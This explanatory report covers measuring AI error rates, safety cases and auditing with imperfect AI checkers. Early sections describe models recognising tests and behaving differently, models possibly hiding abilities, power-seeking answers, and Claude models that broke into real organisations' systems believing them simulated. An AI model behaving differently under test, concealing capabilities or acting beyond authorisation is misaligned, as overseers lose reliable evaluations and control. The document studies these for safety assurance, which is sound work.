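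To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. When they predicted from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result, compared with 72% in their wider comparison. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts was too low almost three quarters of the time. In another experiment, they predicted how often instructions such as "act as a health assistant" would lead a model to choose a power-seeking answer. The typical error was a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

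An error of a factor of ten is impressive for an event that never occurred in the test, and a developer can use such a forecast to decide what to fix before release. But it can't replace an upper limit in a safety argument. The line depends on ten prompts, so another test set may give a different forecast, and the published method doesn't include a confidence interval. The researchers also checked it only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, while popular chatbots handle billions of prompts. They expect the line to continue beyond the range they checked, but haven't shown that it does.

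They also drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts when an attempt fails. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists several newer methods for estimating rare failures, along with OpenAI's *deployment simulation*, which measures how often a behavior occurs on prompts resembling real use. The simulation addresses the difference between test and use more directly, but it becomes imprecise when the behavior is very rare.

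### When a system recognises the test

All these methods, from the zero-failure rule to the forecasts, rely on the tests resembling real use. If the mix of questions differs, testers can often correct for it by reweighting the results, but reweighting can't correct for a system behaving differently because it is being tested.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Repeating the laboratory test would have kept producing clean results. Researchers discovered the excess pollution by measuring cars on the road.

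A language model can do this without being programmed to. If it has read many descriptions of AI tests, it may recognise one from an artificial scenario, an implausible company name or a temptation that is too convenient. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only 300 of 3,000 clean trials are then evidence about its behavior in normal use, so the upper limit for the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.1%. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean trials can provide a limit. Testers usually don't know what share of tests a model recognises, so this correction is hard to make in practice.

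The forecasts by Jones and colleagues have the same weakness. If a model recognises that it is being tested, even the most dangerous prompts may have a far lower elicitation probability than they would in use, and the forecast will be extrapolated from a line fitted to ten values that are too low.

A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A model that believes real systems are simulated may do things to them that it would refuse to do if it knew they were real. In such a case, the test overstates how often the model would misbehave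 in ordinary use.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of exercises in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had overlooked a set of records that contained a fourth. A wider search then covered 481 million records, of which an automatic scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four again is some evidence that the search works, but four known incidents are too few to show that it would catch, say, 90% of unknown ones.

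Monitoring real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, and developers can also build tests from real conversations to make them harder for a system to recognise. Neither method helps much when a single failure would be catastrophic.

### From an error rate to a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An error rate can be one piece of that evidence. Take a hospital that wants an AI tool to turn doctors' dictation into medication lists, with a pharmacist checking every list:

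| Step in the argument | Figure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lists written in a year | 100,000 | Hospital records |
| Lists with a wrong dose | At most 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 test dictations with no wrong dose |
| Wrong doses the pharmacist misses | At most 5% | 60 planted errors, all caught |
| Missed doses that cause serious harm | At most 20% | Doctors' review of past errors |

Multiplying the figures gives 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.2, or up to one seriously harmed patient a year. Only the second row came from testing the AI tool. The third may be too optimistic, because a pharmacist who knows an audit is under way will probably check more carefully than one who has seen 900 correct lists in a row. The fourth assumes the tool's wrong doses are like the ones people used to write. If the tool sometimes misplaces a decimal point, the share of wrong doses that cause serious harm could be much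 higher than 20%.

The hospital also has to decide whether harm to one patient a year is acceptable, and no test can settle that. The tool looks like a clear improvement if handwritten lists used to harm five patients a year, but not if they harmed none.

The rest of the case has to show that the calculation will stay valid. The hospital needs to specify which wards and languages the case covers, who watches for new kinds of error, and who can switch the tool off. Pan and colleagues call the equivalent document a *reliability case*, and want it to list the events that require new evidence, such as a change of model. Waymo similarly presents its crash statistics as a check after release, and bases its decision that a software release is safe enough on a safety case completed beforehand.

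For catastrophic harm from advanced AI, there is no measured error rate, because measuring one would require letting several catastrophes happen. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) instead uses eight claims to argue that the risk from *misalignment* is low, where misalignment means that its models pursue aims their developers and users don't want. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior. Others are that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment did exist. Anthropic lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

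METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

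Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. They could not run their own tests of the models as part of this review, so their criticism concerns how well the argument supports its conclusion and doesn't show that the models are misaligned.

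The outside experts' reason for agreeing that the risk was low matters, because evidence that a model *can't* cause a catastrophe no longer applies once a more capable model arrives, even if every measured error rate stays the same or improves. Until then, that evidence is useful even if the model recognises every test of its intentions, provided that it isn't hiding its abilities. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that catastrophic risk from AI that speeds up AI research had also been low in July, but that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for that risk. Once Anthropic can no longer argue that its models are too limited to cause a catastrophe, it will have to rely on its safeguards and its evidence about the models' aims, which METR found less persuasive.

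## How can an auditor rely on outputs that contain errors?

An auditor can use a tool that makes mistakes, provided that someone checks the right part of its output. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 supplier invoices to examine, and 1% of them are faulty. The auditor runs an AI checker with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 95%, so it catches 95% of the faulty invoices and correctly passes 95% of the sound ones:

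| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Passed | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The checker correctly classifies 95% of sound invoices and 95% of faulty ones, yet 84% of its flags are false alarms. Sound invoices outnumber faulty ones 99 to 1, so the 5% of sound invoices it wrongly flags far outnumber the 95% of faulty invoices it catches.

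### What a flag supports

The flags help an auditor decide where to look. An auditor who reads the 590 flagged invoices will find 95 faulty ones, while reading 590 invoices at random would find about six. At ten minutes per invoice, reading the flagged ones takes about 98 hours, and reading all the invoices would take about 1,700.

A flagged invoice has only a 16% chance of being faulty, so a flag is a poor basis for a finding against any one supplier. The number of flags is also a poor estimate of the number of faults. An auditor who reported that all the flagged invoices, 5.9% of the total, were faulty would be wrong by a factor of six.

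Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the sensitivity and *t* for the specificity. Then

share of flags that are right = *sb* / [*sb* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *b*)]

For the same checker, this gives:

| Share of invoices that are faulty | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 95% |

A seller who tests the checker on a set of invoices, half of them faulty, can truthfully report that 95% of its flags are right. If only 1% of invoices are faulty, the checker would need a specificity of about 99.95% to match that figure. Having someone read the flagged invoices is usually easier than making the checker that specific.

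### Estimating what the checker missed

An auditor who reads only the flagged invoices will miss the five faulty ones among the 9,410 that the checker passed. Lawyers have the same problem when they use software to select relevant documents for a lawsuit, because the other side will want to know what was discarded. They read a random sample of the discarded documents and call the share that are relevant the *elusion rate*.

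Suppose the auditor reads 400 random passed invoices and finds no faults. If only five among all the passed invoices are faulty, this will happen about 80% of the time. By the 3/*n* rule, up to 0.75% of the passed invoices could still be faulty, which is about 70. The checker's sensitivity could then be as low as 95 out of 165, or 58%. The sample rules out hundreds of missed faults, but it can't confirm that the checker catches 95% of faults.

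To lower the limit from 70 missed faults to 20, the auditor would have to examine about 1,300 invoices and find no faults. Even a checker that had missed only five faults would fail this test about half the time.

Whether 70 missed faults matter depends on how much money they involve. If each costs €200, the total is €14,000, which a large company could ignore, but a single faulty invoice for €2 million would be serious. Auditors therefore often read every item above a certain value and sample the rest.

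After 990 readings (590 flagged invoices and 400 passed ones), the auditor knows that between 95 and about 165 invoices are faulty, assuming that the readers recognise every fault. With a plain random sample of 990, the auditor would find about ten faulty invoices and estimate the total at between 55 and 185. Using the checker therefore makes the estimate more precise and uncovers 85 more faults to correct.

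### Correcting a total with a small sample

Sometimes an auditor needs only an overall figure, and there are too many flags to read. Suppose a property company has 10,000 leases, and the auditor wants to know what share give the tenant an option to renew. The true share is about half. A language model labels each lease correctly 95% of the time, and people can read only 400 of the leases.

The 400 human labels alone give a margin of error of 4.9 points. The model's 10,000 labels would give a much smaller margin, but around a figure that may be wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine the two:

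estimate = average AI label on all items + average of (human label − AI label) on the checked items

A label is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Suppose the model labels 52% of all leases "yes" for having a renewal option. In the 400 leases that people read, 12 of the model's "yes" labels and 8 of its "no" labels were wrong. The human label minus the model's label averages (8 − 12)/400, or −1 percentage point, so the corrected estimate is 51%.

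The squared standard error of this estimate has two parts, with *N* for all the items and *n* for the checked ones:

variance of AI labels / *N* + variance of (human − AI) / *n*

When half the human labels are 1 and half are 0, their variance is 0.25. The differences are zero for 95% of the leases, so their variance is only 0.05. The margin of error therefore falls from 4.9 to 2.4 points. Human labels alone would require about 1,700 readings to reach that margin. These margins treat the 10,000 leases as a sample from a longer series. As Angelopoulos and colleagues stress, the method makes no assumptions about the model. However, people must check a random sample. If they picked the leases that looked difficult, they would correct for the wrong error rate.

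This basic method makes the estimate for the invoices less precise. Nearly all the human labels are 0, so their variance is about 0.01, and 400 of them alone give a margin of about 1.0 point. The checker disagrees with people on 5% of the invoices, mostly through false alarms, and the variance of those differences is nearly 0.05. Because the differences vary more than the labels, the margin grows to 2.2 points. Passing every invoice would be right 99% of the time, so a checker with 95% accuracy adds little.

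*PPI++* (2023) avoids this loss by choosing how much weight to give the AI labels. Written with a weight λ, the estimate is

λ × average AI label on unchecked items + average of (human label − λ × AI label) on checked items

The auditor ignores the AI's labels when λ = 0 and uses the basic method when λ = 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the AI's labels are biased. The best λ is about 0.87 for the leases, which brings the margin to about 2.3 points, and about 0.15 for the invoices, which brings it to about 0.9 points.

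The gain on the invoices is tiny because the correlation between the checker's labels and the human ones is only 0.38, compared with 0.90 for the leases. Even unlimited AI labels would cut the variance by no more than the square of the correlation, which is about 14% for the invoices and 81% for the leases. The auditor also has to choose the weight from a sample with about four faulty invoices, too few to trust either the weight or the interval. When faults are rare, reading all the flagged items and sampling the rest is the better method.

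### Auditing an AI system with an AI judge

The same calculations apply when the items are a chatbot's answers and the checker is an AI judge with the same sensitivity and specificity. If the developer reduces the chatbot's error rate from 10% to 1%, the share of the judge's flags that are correct drops from 68% to 16%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

The standard correction for a judge's mistakes requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which may differ from one chatbot to another. Prediction-powered inference instead uses human checks of a random sample of the audited chatbot's answers. An auditor should choose the judge whose verdicts correlate best with the human ones, since this saves the most human work.

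Monitoring AI agents is harder because serious misbehaviour is much rarer. If 100 of an agent's 10 million actions are unauthorised, a monitor with 95% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity will catch 95 of them and flag about 10,000 harmless actions. Sampling the unflagged actions would almost never turn up one of the five it missed. To measure the monitor's sensitivity, the auditor would have to plant unauthorised actions in the log, and the result would apply only to the kinds that someone had thought to plant.

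### When the second check repeats the first mistake

Many organisations have a person review the AI's verdicts and assume that few errors will get past both. Suppose the reviewer working alone misses 10% of faulty invoices and the AI misses 5%. If they made their mistakes independently, 10% × 5%, or 0.5%, of faulty invoices would get past both.

Suppose the reviewer sees the checker's verdicts and accepts four out of five passed invoices without reading them. The reviewer will catch only 18% (20% × 90%) of the faults the checker missed. About 4.1% of all faults will get through, eight times the result of the earlier multiplication.

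Deference also leads reviewers to confirm false alarms. If the reviewer confirms 90% of the 95 real faults and 20% of the 495 false alarms, the audit will report about 86 real faults and 99 that don't exist. The 20% figure may be too low, since people who consulted the assistant in the "cognitive surrender" experiments accepted about 80% of its wrong answers, though those puzzles were designed to mislead.

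The auditor can reduce this effect by shuffling the 590 flagged invoices with the 400 randomly chosen passed ones and removing the checker's verdicts. Reviewers then have to judge every invoice themselves, and one round of reading covers both the flags and the sample of passed items. They lose the checker's explanations, such as a note that the bank account differs from the one in the contract, but the auditor can show them these after they record a verdict.

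#### Shared errors between models

A second AI model doesn't tire or defer in the same way, but it may have learned the same mistakes. If two models each miss a share *p* of the faults and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, then

share missed by both = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two models each miss a share *p* = 5% of the faults, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same fault 0.25% of the time. A correlation of 0.1 between their misses raises this to about 0.7%, and a correlation of 0.4 raises it to about 2.2%.

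Recent measurements suggest that models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was 97% for two closely related models from Meta. Models agreed on errors more often when they came from the same developer, were similar in size, or were more accurate. Replacing both checkers with more accurate ones may therefore make their remaining errors more alike, even if there are fewer of them.

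*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong on a test of Colombian law, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models were each right only 70% of the time but made independent mistakes, a majority would be right on about 95% of questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the test questions, but nobody could tell which one without the answer key. Giving the better models more votes might help, but an auditor would need checked answers to know which models those are.

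Using models from different companies reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and found that they shared some confident mistakes. On six questions, all four models were wrong. The sample is very small, and at least one of the comparisons wasn't statistically significant. The paper's warning that agreement between companies' models isn't itself evidence of correctness goes too far.

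Suppose two models each answer 80% of multiple-choice questions correctly, and each question has three wrong options. If their errors are independent and they pick wrong options at random, an answer they agree on is right about 98% of the time. If instead both are wrong on the same 10% of questions, and give the same wrong answer on 8% of all questions, an answer they agree on is right about 90% of the time. That is still more accurate than either model alone, but an auditor who assumed independence would expect about 2% of the shared answers to be wrong, when about 10% are.

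The same applies to panels of AI judges. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a paper titled "Nine judges, two effective votes". By the usual formula for the variance of an average, *m* equally good judges with a correlation of *ρ* are equivalent to *m* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. Nine judges are therefore equivalent to two independent ones when the correlation is about 0.44.

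Without evidence that two checks fail independently, an auditor can claim only that together they miss no more than the better one misses alone, which here is 5%. To justify a lower figure, the auditor can run both checks on a few hundred invoices with known faults and count how many get past both. The second check should also use different evidence from the first. A second model that reads the same invoice may accept the same forged delivery date, while a clerk who compares the invoice with the warehouse's records might notice it.

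### What auditing rules require

International auditing standards distinguish between looking for faults and estimating how many there are. Under ISA 530, the standard on sampling, every item must have a chance of selection, and auditors project the errors they find onto the whole set. ISA 500, on audit evidence, also lets auditors pick out particular items, such as suspicious ones, but they can't project those results in the same way. Items flagged by an AI checker belong with these hand-picked items. Even if the software scans all 10,000 invoices in a set, the auditor still needs evidence about the ones it passed.

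In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, announced its first guidance on AI in audits (FRC, 2025). The guidance introduced no new requirements, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Accounting Firms Get First Guidance on Using AI in Audits* (2025). Its example is a hypothetical tool that looks for unusual accounting entries (XBRL International, *Auditing with AI?*, 2025). Auditors must document such a tool in each audit file, but the firm can keep some information about its development and operation centrally (FRC, *AI in audit*, 2025).

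The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025), published alongside the guidance, examined how the six largest UK firms approve automated tools. All six tested whether a tool's output was reliable before auditors used the tool. Only two recorded the tool's limitations on the approval form, though others covered them in training. The firms generally retested a tool only after a change, and mostly relied on the person responsible for it to notice when a retest was due. One firm required a retest at least every three years.

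The FRC found "no formal monitoring performed by the firms to quantify the audit quality impact" of the tools. Firms mainly counted how many teams used the more popular ones, typically to manage licences. They couldn't say whether audits had got better or worse since the tools were introduced, though the tools may still have been accurate, and someone may have tested them. The evidence dates from 2024, when the firms used generative AI only for things like chatbots that assist staff, and their practices may have changed since.

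The web version of the review carries a warning that an AI tool converted it from a PDF and that no person verified the result. This is a sensible use of unchecked output, because the warning is prominent and readers who need certainty can go to the verified original.

In 2026 the FRC published further guidance, this time on generative AI and agents, with examples such as summarising board minutes and reviewing contracts. ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* explains that how much to check is a matter of professional judgement and depends on the tool and its use. A missed remark in a summary of minutes may do little harm if the auditor also reads the minutes, while a missed contract clause could put revenue in the wrong year. ICAS's *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* adds that the human auditor is always ultimately responsible.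 *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* (Umesh, 2026) reports that in November the FRC also issued guidance on staying independent of clients when using technology.

The IAASB, which sets international auditing standards, is also revising its rules. Cohn (2026) reports in *IAASB proposes to revise audit standards for new tech risks* that it proposed changes to three standards in August. In November it began its *Technology Quality Management Guide Series*, on how firms should manage AI tools. Umesh (2026) describes the first guide as one of four in *IAASB issues initial guidance on AI tools in audit quality management*.

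The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates audits of listed companies in the US, amended its standards on software-based analysis in 2024, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Auditors who use software to pick out items must evaluate whether those items point to misstatements or weak controls, so they can't rely on a list of flags alone. The American Institute of CPAs published a practice aid in October 2026. Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, reports that it covers both the client's use of AI and the auditor's, and warns that AI can distort evidence and judgements without stronger controls and supervision.

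Audit firms are trying AI on larger parts of the job. The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026) reports on KPMG's first AI-based audit of a UK-listed company. KPMG said the technology asked better questions than its own accountants about aspects of the client's finances, though people still had to intervene. This is KPMG's own assessment of a single pilot. The claim is also about choosing what to investigate, and a good question can be useful even if most of the answers reveal no problem.

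### References that nobody checked

In 2025 Deloitte Australia gave the Australian government a report that contained apparent AI-generated errors. According to Pan and colleagues, these included references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The report was an independent assessment of a welfare compliance system, not a financial audit. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the false references after publication. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of a language model, and refunded part of its fee.

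A small spot check can catch invented references. If 15 of a report's 150 references were invented, looking up 20 at random would expose at least one about 90% of the time. But the sample would probably miss others, so a reviewer who finds one has to check the whole list, which would take seven and a half hours at three minutes per reference.

Checking every reference makes more sense than estimating an error rate. Each one is quick to look up, and a single invented court quotation can discredit a report even if the other 149 references are genuine. The reviewer also has to read the relevant passage, because a real judgment may not support the claim it is cited for.

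### Error rates in court

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed a scientific method's "known or potential rate of error" among the factors judges should consider before admitting expert testimony. The Court set no maximum error rate. The other factors include whether anyone has tested the method and whether experts generally accept it.

A low error rate can mislead a jury that doesn't know the base rate. Suppose the police search a million photographs with software that wrongly matches one face in 10,000. About 100 innocent people will match. Even if the culprit's photograph is in the collection and matches too, only one of about 101 matches is right. A witness could truthfully testify that the software's false match rate is 0.01%, but a match with no other evidence would have about a 1% chance of identifying the culprit.

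An expert witness who relies on AI already has to meet the reliability requirements of Federal Rule of Evidence 702. Those requirements don't cover AI output that reaches the court without an expert, for example through an officer who ran a face search but doesn't know how the software works. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reproduces the text of a proposed rule that would have applied the same requirements to such "machine-generated evidence". According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee responsible for evidence rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, and the public could comment until February 2026.

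The committee decided in May 2026 not to take that draft forward. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad, and that they disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admissible without an expert. The committee's new draft refers to artificial intelligence and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error".

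The explanatory note to the new draft lists much of what a careful auditor would check. Judges would consider whether someone had validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether evaluators independent of the developer had tested it, and whether the other side had access to it. A text detector tested only on research abstracts would have trouble meeting the first criterion in a dispute over marketing copy. The note also allows for systems that nobody can explain, if an expert can describe their training and show, for instance through validation studies, that they rarely err. Preferring an expert seems sensible even when such studies exist, because someone has to tell the jury which error rate applies to the case.

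Rule 707 remains a draft and may never take effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* put the earliest possible effective date more than three years away.

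No evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, according to a paper by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin (summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026). Bellin looks for a solution in the hearsay rule, which generally excludes statements made outside the courtroom. The committee considers that rule a poor fit because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, which lawyers can't do with a model.
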